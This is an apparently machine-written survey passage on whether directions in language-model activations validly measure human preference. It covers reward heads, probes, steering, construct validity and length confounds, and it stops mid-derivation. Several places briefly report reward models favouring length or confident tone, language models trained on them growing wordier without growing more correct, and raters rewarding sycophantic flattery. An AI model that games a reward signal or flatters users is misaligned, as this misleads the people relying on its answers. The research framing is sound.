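# Validating internal representation directions as measures of human preference

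## Directions in a language model and the scores read from them

A preference direction is a line through the space of a language model's internal representations, chosen so that text people like should lie further along it than text they like less. An output's position along the line gives a score, and developers use scores like this to rank answers, label training data and train other models. The score may instead track an answer's length or cheerfulness if people happened to choose longer or more cheerful answers in the data. Psychologists also measure things they can't observe directly, and they have long had methods for catching errors like this.

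### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. According to Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A reply of 200 tokens therefore produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers.

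Anyone who wants one score for a reply therefore has to decide where to take it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe two common choices. One is the activation at the last token, which can carry information from everything before it, and the other is the average over all tokens of the reply. Across 576 configurations, the best place to take the score changed from one benchmark to the next. They studied whether a program is correct, not whether people like it, but the same problem probably applies to measuring preference.

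A direction is a vector d with as many entries as an activation and a length of exactly 1. The projection score of an activation h is the dot product of the two:

s = d·h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + d₃h₃ + …

For example, in three dimensions, the direction d = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) has length 1 because 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. Reply A, with activation (3, 0, 3), scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and reply B, with activation (0, 3, −3), scores 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so A ranks above B. Reply C, with activation (0, 3, 3), also scores 3, although its activation is quite different from A's, because the score keeps only the component along d. It discards the other two dimensions, and in the model above it would discard 4,095.

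Scores read from directions in a language model generally assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, state as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. Human preference is complex, and there is no guarantee that it lies along a line. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collected evidence for and against the hypothesis in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. They have also found that no single direction captures the days of the week, which lie on a circle, or the numbers in two-digit sums, which lie on a spiral.

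The survey describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for a linear rule that would recover which squares held black stones and which held white, and got 62 to 75% right. When they defined the property as "my stones" and "your stones" instead, they got 99% right with the same model and board. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is testable only once it names the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. They also distinguish the claim that a linear rule can decode a property from the activations from the claim that the model uses that information to produce its output, which the literature often confuses. If a direction's scores match people's choices, that supports the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

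### Reward models already work this way

Much of the data on human preference comes as preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, with a label recording which one a person chose. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, began life in the matching of players in games. Each reply gets a number r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

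P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

A reward model is a language model that developers train on preference pairs until its scores fit the choices in those pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual penalty for each pair as −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, so training raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. Only the difference between the two scores affects the penalty, so adding 10 to both changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Training also never compares replies to different prompts, such as one about tax law and one about soup, so a 3 on one prompt and a 2 on another are poor grounds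 for thinking that people would like the first reply more.

In the standard design the score comes from a reward head, a final linear layer that takes the activation h at the last token and computes

r = w·h + b

where w is a learned vector and b a constant. Divide w by its own length and the result is a direction d. The reward is then the projection score d·h, multiplied by the length of w and shifted by b. Neither step alters the order of the replies, so anyone who ranks replies with a standard reward model is ranking them by a projection score. Nadaf builds a whole toolkit on this observation, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, treat five publicly available reward models in the same form. Some designs do not fit. ArmoRM, the second model in Nadaf's study, scores each reply on 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single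 reward direction.

Preference directions are thus already widely used, mostly under the name "reward models". Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Probing Preference Representations* that reward models are commonly used to pick the best of several candidate replies and to supply the training signal when developers fine-tune a language model. Both uses favour replies that score high on whatever the direction measures, which may not be human preference. Liu and colleagues note that reward models can favour length or a confident tone, and a language model trained on such rewards may become wordier or more confident without becoming more correct.

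### Why people also use probes

A probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations while the model stays frozen. It is much smaller than a reward model, which is usually trained by adjusting a whole network. Researchers collect activations for replies that people chose and replies that people rejected, then use one of several methods to fit a direction that separates the two groups.

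Probes can be fitted with few labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted probes to at most 500 preference pairs and then used the probes to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, the probes matched the human label 57 to 62% of the time. This is modest compared with the 50% expected by chance, but the annotators agreed with one another only about 63% of the time. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar 61.9% on the same collection with an unrelated model. A baseline fitted to length and vector size reached 53.2%, so length does not fully explain the second probe's accuracy.

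Probes need little extra computation when the model they read has already processed the text, because the activations already exist. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations in which serious harm might follow. These probes measured the stakes of a conversation, not preference, and did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Scoring text from another source requires running the model over it first, which removes most of the saving.

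The third attraction is access to the model's internal state. Researchers can instead ask a model which of two replies is better, but small models are bad at this. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 0.6B to judge HH-RLHF pairs, its answers matched the human label 49.6% of the time, whereas a probe on its activations reached 57.7%. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, found a gap in larger models too. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human judges had compared, probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters agreed with the judges more closely than the models' prompted answers did. So the activations contain information about the labels that the models' answers don't reflect, but that information may not be about preference.

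### Intervening on a direction

A score is only an observation, so researchers have to intervene on a direction to learn whether it affects the model's behavior.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αd. This raises the projection score at that point by exactly α. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this form of steering as its basic setting. If the output then changes as the direction's supposed meaning predicts, the direction has some causal effect on the output.

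Removal subtracts the component of the activation along the direction, replacing h with h − (d·h)d. In the example above, this changes reply A's activation from (3, 0, 3) to (1, −2, 2), which has a score of 0. If a behaviour survives removal, it did not depend on that direction alone.

### What it takes for a measurement to be valid

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and infer from several indicators. Anxiety and human preference are both constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that a measurement has construct validity when it accurately reflects the construct it is meant to capture, and traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

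Suppose a clinic writes an anxiety questionnaire with items such as "I find it hard to concentrate", "I sleep badly" and "small tasks feel like too much", and adds up the answers. The total is a weighted sum, as is a projection score. Patients fill in the questionnaire twice, a week apart, and get nearly the same totals. This is evidence of reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A psychiatrist then interviews the patients, and those with high totals tend to be the ones the psychiatrist finds anxious. Such agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is called convergent validity.

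An exhausted parent of a newborn would tick every item on the clinic's questionnaire, so its totals rise and fall almost perfectly with those from a questionnaire about tiredness. The clinic's questionnaire therefore lacks discriminant validity, which requires that measures of different constructs not agree strongly.

The first two checks could not have revealed this problem. Tired people are mostly still tired a week later, so their totals stay similar. Anxious people often sleep badly, so a measure of tiredness will agree fairly well with a psychiatrist's verdict on anxiety. To expose the problem, researchers need to give the same people a separate measure of tiredness, the rival construct, and correlate the two sets of scores. Psychologists compare such correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

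The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Researchers have used psychologists' factor models to extract general capabilities from benchmark results, and Kearns found that these capabilities were often proxies for model size. Length, like tiredness, is a possible confound for preference directions, meaning a property that is distinct from the preference being measured but correlated with it in the data. A direction that measured only length could still give stable scores and agree with many human choices.

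### People's preferences and the model's own

The term "preference vector" also has a different meaning in research on models' own choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks. They computed a utility for each task from the model's choices and fitted a probe to the utilities. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they added the probe's direction to the first task's tokens in Gemma and subtracted it from the second's, the chance that Gemma picked the first task went from about 0.01 at one extreme of the steering strength to about 0.99 at the other.

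That is strong evidence that the direction predicts the model's choices, but not that it predicts people's, because the labels came from the model. A human preference probe is fitted in much the same way, and the results may overlap, since developers train chat models on human preferences. The results can also differ. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil persona, the scores reversed, so that responses carrying out harmful tasks scored higher than responses carrying out benign ones, even though people's preferences had not changed.

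Testing a direction against labels from people can show whether it predicts human choices, but not why. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One reply correctly explains in a sentence that they generate energy. The other is a long technical passage that wrongly says they translate genetic messages into proteins. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gives the first reply 1.23 and the second −0.92, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means a 90% chance that a person prefers the first, and the human label agrees. Because the first reply is both correct and shorter, a direction that measured either correctness or brevity would have predicted the label. If the correct reply were also the shorter one in ten thousand more pairs, both directions would still score perfectly.

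## Which human preference is being measured

Whether a direction measures human preference depends on which preference its user means. Labelled preference is what the people who labelled the data chose, for whatever reason, and intended preference is what the user stated in advance that the score should measure. A direction can track labelled preference perfectly and still fail to measure intended preference.

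Other measurements have the same gap. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of software that is supposed to measure employee quality but uses past salary instead. Such software could predict salaries accurately and still measure quality poorly, because pay also depends on factors such as bargaining and discrimination. The example builds on a framework from *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), in which Jacobs and Wallach brought construct validity into machine learning from education, psychology and political science. They ask researchers to state the assumptions that link an unobservable construct to observable data. For a preference direction, the construct is how much people would prefer a reply, the data are activations, and the link is a dot product.

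Their framework treats validity as a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which discusses language models as judges, lists several components of validity. One is content validity, which requires a measure to capture every relevant aspect of the construct. A direction that tracked only brevity would fail this requirement even if people want brief replies, because they also want correct ones.

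### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a measurement valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three influential accounts, and a preference direction has to meet different requirements under each.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities that no single criterion can adequately define. Such a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things that researchers can observe. In one example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should agree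 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and with an established anxiety scale, and it should have little to do with social class or career aims. If all these predictions hold, ambition is no longer a good explanation.

A network for a preference direction might predict that the score rises when someone corrects an error in a reply, matches the choices of a new group of raters, and stays the same when someone pads the reply with repetition. A direction that tracked length could match the raters' choices, but its score would change when the reply was padded.

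Samuel Messick proposed the inferential account in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined it. On this account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so a developer has to justify each step from the score to the decision. For example, a developer who wants to use a direction to pick the best of eight replies has to show that the people who labelled the data resemble the people who will read the replies, and that a ranking that works for typical pairs also works among eight good candidates. The same direction might be valid for this purpose but not for training a model, because training can produce replies unlike any the labellers saw. Freiesleben objects that the account gives little guidance on what the score measures, which is a serious gap when the construct is as vague as preference.

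The causal account has the simplest definition. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score and worry less about how the score correlates with other things.

To validate a preference direction, it seems useful to require that the qualities that make people prefer a reply also raise its score on that direction. If people prefer a reply because it is correct, then changing only its correctness should change the score. This is harder to establish than a correlation, but researchers can test it. A stricter standard, that people's liking for a reply must cause its score, would rule out every preference direction, because the model computes the score before anyone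 has read the reply.

Freiesleben favours the network account, but for measuring capabilities such as reasoning rather than preference. One objection to the causal account is that it's unclear whether a language model has reasoning as an internal attribute at all. This objection is weaker for preference, since the preferences in question belong to people. Borsboom's main objection to networks is that few psychological terms can be pinned down by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running one more benchmark on a language model is easy. That answer applies only partly to preference, because scoring another thousand replies is easy but someone still has to pay people to judge them.

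Freiesleben notes that the accounts are also compatible. A developer can decide which preference matters based on how the score will be used, derive predictions from that decision, and check by experiment whether the right qualities change the score. All three steps require stating the intended preference, which is difficult without knowing what people reward in practice.

### What people reward when they rate replies

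Some of the most detailed evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important attributes of an AI's responses, such as being factual or safe, were to them. They then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers from 1,396 people. They computed twelve features from the text of each answer and estimated how the rating changed when one feature rose by one standard deviation. They compared only answers to the same prompt, and controlled for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows eight of the twelve features.

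| Feature of the answer | Difference in rating (points) | Meant to match a survey question? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Yes |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 | No |
| Praise, such as "great question" | +0.09 | No |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 | Yes |

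Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. But the study is observational, and the answers were short. PRISM's researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. The result is therefore about the difference between a short paragraph and a slightly longer one, and is a poor guide to whether people prefer three pages to one.

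In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the same participants in 2025 and had them choose between four models without knowing which was which. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The replies were again short, averaging between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model.

Length matters much less in HH-RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen replies were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones, which fits the length-based baseline's weak result there. A direction fitted to PRISM is therefore much more likely to pick up length than one fitted to HH-RLHF.

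Sentiment seems to matter even less. Oprea and Bâra report a correlation of about 0.017 between a reply's sentiment and whether people chose it, and about −0.007 for markers of politeness. The PRISM figure for sentiment is also small, and it comes from a different dataset and method. But a single linear correlation near zero can hide effects that cancel out. For example, people might like a cheerful tone in a recipe and dislike it in a reply about a funeral.

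Simple word counts may also miss the kind of warmth that people reward. Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. With length held constant, each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The corresponding increases were 4.88 points for concrete, tailored content and 1.11 for attempts to build a personal relationship. A direction that shows no correlation with sentiment could therefore still favour flattery.

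All of these studies started with a list of features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that nobody had thought to list. They converted each reply to a text embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, so they capture much of what is predictable in people's choices.

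The method distinguishes whether a preference is measurable in a dataset from whether it is expressed there. A preference is measurable only if paired replies differ on it. If both replies in every pair are equally polite, the labels contain no information about politeness, so there is no basis for using a direction fitted to them to score it. A preference is expressed if the difference also predicts which reply people chose.

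Many of the expressed preferences concern style. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' replies, headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Some preferences would also alarm a developer. The largest effect Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was a 31-point penalty for refusals, and many of the refused requests were toxic. A direction that matched these votes would measure labelled preference well, but most developers wouldn't want to use it.

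Preference labels can mislead about why annotators chose a reply. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the person had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A direction fitted to their labels could still penalise sustainability itself, even when someone asks how to waste less food.

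### Is length a confound or a part of preference?

Length is harder to classify than sustainability, because longer replies often do contain more of what people want.

Some of the evidence suggests that people value fuller replies for their own sake. Chen and colleagues searched written comments and detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and for shorter answers from only 7%. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings, which would be hard to explain if length merely fooled people. Length also counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and a good answer probably needs more room in those cases.

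Other evidence suggests that raters use length as a shortcut. Few people check every fact in a reply, so they judge its quality partly by what they can easily see. Chen and colleagues report that participants judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, while the number of names and figures per 100 words made almost no difference to that judgement. This evidence is inconclusive because, at a constant number of facts per 100 words, a longer answer contains more facts, so the raters may have been right. The study had no independent check of the answers' accuracy. Chen and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were, which shows that style can mislead raters.

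Both explanations are probably partly true. The written requests are good evidence that part of the effect is a real preference for detail, at least among replies of about 50 words. It is unknown how much of the rest is a shortcut, and measuring that would require pairs of replies that differ in length but not in content.

Even with a complete answer to that question, how to treat length would still depend on what the score is for. If a company wants to predict which reply visitors to a voting site will pick, the preference it wants to measure is the labelled one. Length then belongs in the score even if it works entirely as a shortcut, because removing it would make the predictions worse. If the company instead wants to choose answers to tax questions, its users presumably want the reply they would choose if they could check the facts, so extra length should count only when the extra text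 contains something they need. Training a model with the score calls for more caution, because the model can easily make its replies far longer than any that the raters rewarded.

Whether length counts as part of preference can change a study's conclusion, as an experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows. One of their four models received a description of the user, either basic demographics or a summary of past preferences, to make its replies more personal. Participants picked it as their favourite in 17.7% of trials, against 22.0% for the same kind of model without a description. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 262 characters against 306, and once the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. Personalised prompting therefore did harm if length is part of preference, but there is no clear evidence that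 it did if length is a confound.

Adjusting for length removes the advantage of useful detail along with that of padding, since both make a reply longer. A developer who wants to reward detail but not padding therefore can't do so by adjusting for word count.

The developer has to choose a definition of preference before running any tests, because the same result can support a direction under one definition and count against it under another. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two people who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means open attacks on others, and the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't.

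They also show how a definition determines how much of a score is error. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity, because 0.40² = 0.16. Suppose that a direction's scores similarly correlate 0.40 with word count. At least 16% of their reliable variation is irrelevant if the developer defined preference as independent of length, but the correlation isn't a fault if the developer counted length as part of preference. A developer who chooses a definition after seeing the correlation can therefore always choose the one that favors the direction.

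A usable definition of the preferred reply might be "the one that the person who asked would choose after reading both in full and learning of any errors, with no credit for repetition." This definition is specific enough to test. If a direction measures this preference, adding a missing step to a set of instructions should raise the score, repeating a step should not, and inserting an error should lower it, however confident the wording.

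### One direction, many people

The definition also has to specify whose preference is being measured, because a direction ranks any set of replies in a single order that is the same for everyone.

In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Suppose those 18% always choose paragraphs and everyone else always chooses lists. The Bradley-Terry formula would then give lists a lead of log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5 points. It would give the same lead if everyone mildly preferred lists and chose them 82% of the time, so the score can't distinguish a divided population from a shared mild preference. Showing everyone lists is reasonable if the preference is shared, but if people are divided, it gives nearly a fifth of them a format they never want.

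People also differ in how much they prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average person's weight on length was 0.23, in units of that person's own spread of ratings, and that stable differences between people in this weight had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower.

Sometimes no single ranking can match the majority preferences of a group. For example, one group of users might rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second group of the same size B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds of all users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No probe that gives each reply a single score can match all three majorities, however much data is available, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

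Pooling data from different sources creates similar conflicts. Movva and colleagues used a language model to mark the same features in several datasets. They found that flippant jokes raised a reply's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets, and a direction fitted to the mixture may mainly reflect how many pairs came from each dataset.

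Fitting a separate direction for each person, the obvious remedy, has so far helped little. Kirk and colleagues tuned one model on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences and another that also learned from each individual's ratings. Participants rated the individual version only 1.46 points higher out of 100. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%. When they estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. The differences between people seem real, but six conversations are too few to learn one person's tastes.

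A pooled direction is a reasonable choice for many purposes, as long as its user says that it measures an average over a particular group. PRISM's participants were paid crowdworkers, LMArena's voters are people who like comparing chatbots, and neither group is a random sample of the people who might read the replies. Asking people what they value doesn't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who called an attribute important gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. When they measured the attributes with simple features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, the average relationship was indistinguishable from zero. When they used other participants' impressions of how each model performed on the attribute, a clear relationship appeared. People apparently do reward the things they say they value, but counting words is often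 a bad way to detect them. Similarly, a direction's score may track what people mean by safety or helpfulness even if it doesn't correlate with a researcher's crude measure of them.

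## How a preference direction is built and how other features enter it

Once developers have defined the preference they want to measure and collected preference pairs, they can compute a direction from those pairs in several ways. The methods differ in how easily length, style and other properties of the replies affect the direction.

### From preference pairs to a direction

The difference of means takes the activations of the chosen and the rejected replies at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

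v = mean(h_chosen) − mean(h_rejected)

Dividing v by its length gives the direction d, which researchers use for both scoring and steering. Anything that differs on average between the two groups ends up in v. Ribeiro and colleagues, who used the method to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, note that it mixes correctness with every incidental difference between those programs.

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from one difference per pair, Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected. It subtracts the average difference from each and finds the direction d along which the results vary most, called the first principal component. Since d and −d fit equally well, researchers use some labelled pairs to decide which one points toward the preferred reply. If replies differ more in length or formatting than in the property of interest, the first component will mostly capture those differences.

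Logistic regression looks for the vector w that makes the recorded choices most probable:

P(chosen reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with w·h as each reply's score. Pairs that w already separates by a wide margin have little influence on the fit, which depends mostly on the difficult pairs.

A small example shows how much the three methods can differ. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first tracking correctness and the second length, and the differences (chosen minus rejected) for three pairs of replies are (1, 3), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The chosen reply is more correct by the same amount in every pair, but longer in only two of the three.

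| Method | Direction | Chosen reply's lead in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83, 0, 1.41 |
| PCA | (0, 1) | 3, −1, 1 |
| Logistic regression | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 |

The average difference is (1, 1), so the difference of means weights correctness and length equally and gives both replies in the second pair the same score. PCA subtracts that average first, which removes correctness because the difference in correctness is the same in every pair, and the resulting direction measures only length. Logistic regression, if it runs long enough without a penalty on large weights, approaches the direction that separates all three pairs by the widest margin, which here is correctness alone. Without the one pair whose chosen reply was shorter, it would also give some weight to length.

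*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a reward model made up of a frozen Gemma 2 model and a trained head. Training such a head with the Bradley-Terry penalty is the same calculation as logistic regression on the activation differences. When developers also train the rest of the network, both the direction and the activations change, and a confound that predicts the labels may become easier to read from the activations.

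A linear probe fitted to the difference between two replies always amounts to scoring each reply separately and subtracting, since w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B. An earlier version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* concluded that preference exists only in the comparison between two replies, because a linear probe on differences had done far better than a probe on single replies. The current version drops that conclusion.

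### Probes that compare two replies

Maiya and colleagues instead compared two versions of the same prompt. The prompt contained both replies, asked which was better, and closed with a sentence that ended in either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". They recorded the activation at the final number in each version and subtracted one from the other. Both versions contain the same two replies, so the subtraction cancels most of what the activations share, probably including much of the information about each reply's length. They also subtracted the average activation for each ending to remove the difference between the words "1" and "2". The remaining difference should mostly reflect which ending fits the model's own assessment of the replies.

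They then fitted one probe by logistic regression on human labels and another by PCA, which needs labels only to fix the sign. Both reached an F1 score of about 0.8 (1 is perfect) on MT-Bench, where the human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time. Six more datasets covered the quality of summaries and stories, and common-sense reasoning. With 5,000 labelled examples, the logistic regression probes also did better than Gemma 2 models they fine-tuned on the same number.

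The PCA direction seems to measure something broader than preference. Maiya and colleagues fitted it to comparisons of news summaries, then applied it to short stories with two possible endings, where it picked the sensible ending with an F1 score of 0.99. The quality of a news summary has little to do with how a story should end, so the direction probably tracks whether the model judges an answer to be right, whatever the question. This is useful, but it means the probe depends on the model's judgement, including any bias towards long or confident replies. Both the probes and prompting lost accuracy on adversarial pairs written to mislead automated judges, although the probes lost less in most cases.

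The method also scores replies in pairs. Ranking eight replies by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons at two model runs each, or 56 runs, whereas a reward model scores each reply separately and needs only eight.

### Activation reward models

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) presents a method that needs at most 130 labelled examples and changes the model's activations instead of only reading them. Researchers turn each example into a question, such as whether a reply meets a stated criterion. They record the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, at the last token of each question and average them over the examples. A search then selects the heads whose averages are most useful for the task. To score a new reply r to a prompt p, researchers ask the same question about it, insert the stored averages at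 the selected heads, and compute

score(r, p) = P("Yes")

The output is a probability that depends on everything the model computes after the insertion. It is therefore not a projection score, so evidence about preference directions may not apply to it.

On RewardBench, a standard collection of reply pairs, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 77.2%, from 72.0% when the model was asked directly. The gain was much larger on a test of length bias, for which the researchers had another model lengthen the incorrect answers while keeping their errors. Qwen picked the correct answer 1.4% of the time when asked directly and 78.4% after they inserted averages from 80 examples. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is no better than chance.

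The 80 examples came from the same part of the benchmark as the test pairs, so the incorrect answer was the lengthened one in both sets. The inserted averages may have made the model favour correct answers, or just shorter ones. Testing pairs in which the correct answer is longer would distinguish these explanations.

### Which layer and which tokens

Maiya and colleagues tested probes at every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The logistic regression probes improved smoothly and were close to their best 40 to 50% of the way through the network. The PCA probes' F1 scores were about 0.5 in the early layers, then jumped, reaching about 0.8 at best. This is probably because logistic regression only needs the information to be present, while PCA needs it to be the largest source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues used one set of labelled pairs to choose the layer and another to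 measure accuracy, a sensible precaution since the best of 30 or so layers will look good partly by luck.

Ribeiro and colleagues used difference-of-means directions to pick the correct program out of four, and accuracy depended heavily on whether they used the last token's activations or averaged activations over the whole program. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, averaging raised OpenCoder's accuracy from 48.6% to 74.8%, but on HumanEval it lowered Mistral's from 64.6% to 49.8%. A developer therefore has to test both options on the kind of text the direction will score.

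Each option also captures different irrelevant information. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent true and false statements. When they took activations at a statement's last word, the main source of variation was sometimes the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. They used the punctuation mark after the statement instead. A preference score taken from a reply's last token might depend on whether the reply ends with an offer of further help. Averaging across tokens reduces the influence of the ending, but also that of a single sentence that makes the whole reply wrong.

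Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, let the training data decide which tokens count. Their method computes a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1 for every token, and combines them as

R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t

It was trained on whether answers were correct, not on preference. When choosing among 64 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to each problem from the MATH benchmark, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, against 53.4% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. Dividing by Σ g_t matters for validity because a plain sum would tend to grow in size with the number of tokens.

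### How length enters through the data

A simplified model shows how much a confound can affect a direction. Suppose that a reply's activation depends only on its quality q, its length l and random noise:

h = q·u_q + l·u_l + noise

Here u_q and u_l are directions, and q and l vary independently across replies, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Quality stands for the intended preference, which in this example does not depend on length. The people who labelled the data also favoured longer replies, so chosen replies exceed rejected ones on average by 0.3 in length as well as 0.4 in quality.

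With enough pairs the noise averages out, and the difference of means is

v = 0.4·u_q + 0.3·u_l

If u_q and u_l are orthogonal, v has length √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives d = 0.8·u_q + 0.6·u_l, so a new reply's score, leaving noise aside, is

s = d·h = 0.8q + 0.6l

The variance of s is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the score correlates 0.8 with quality and 0.6 with length. A reply one standard deviation below average in quality and 1.5 above average in length scores −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, so it ranks above a reply that is average in both. More data of the same kind would not correct this ranking, because it would only estimate the same v more precisely.

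### Why balancing the data is not enough

One remedy is to select pairs so that chosen and rejected replies have the same average length. The difference of means is then 0.4·u_q, so the direction is u_q. If u_q and u_l are orthogonal, the score is q and length no longer affects it.

They may not be orthogonal. Marks and Tegmark cite the superposition hypothesis, on which networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and note that overlapping directions may therefore be typical. Suppose the cosine of the angle between u_q and u_l is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. The score is then

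s = u_q·h = q + 0.3l

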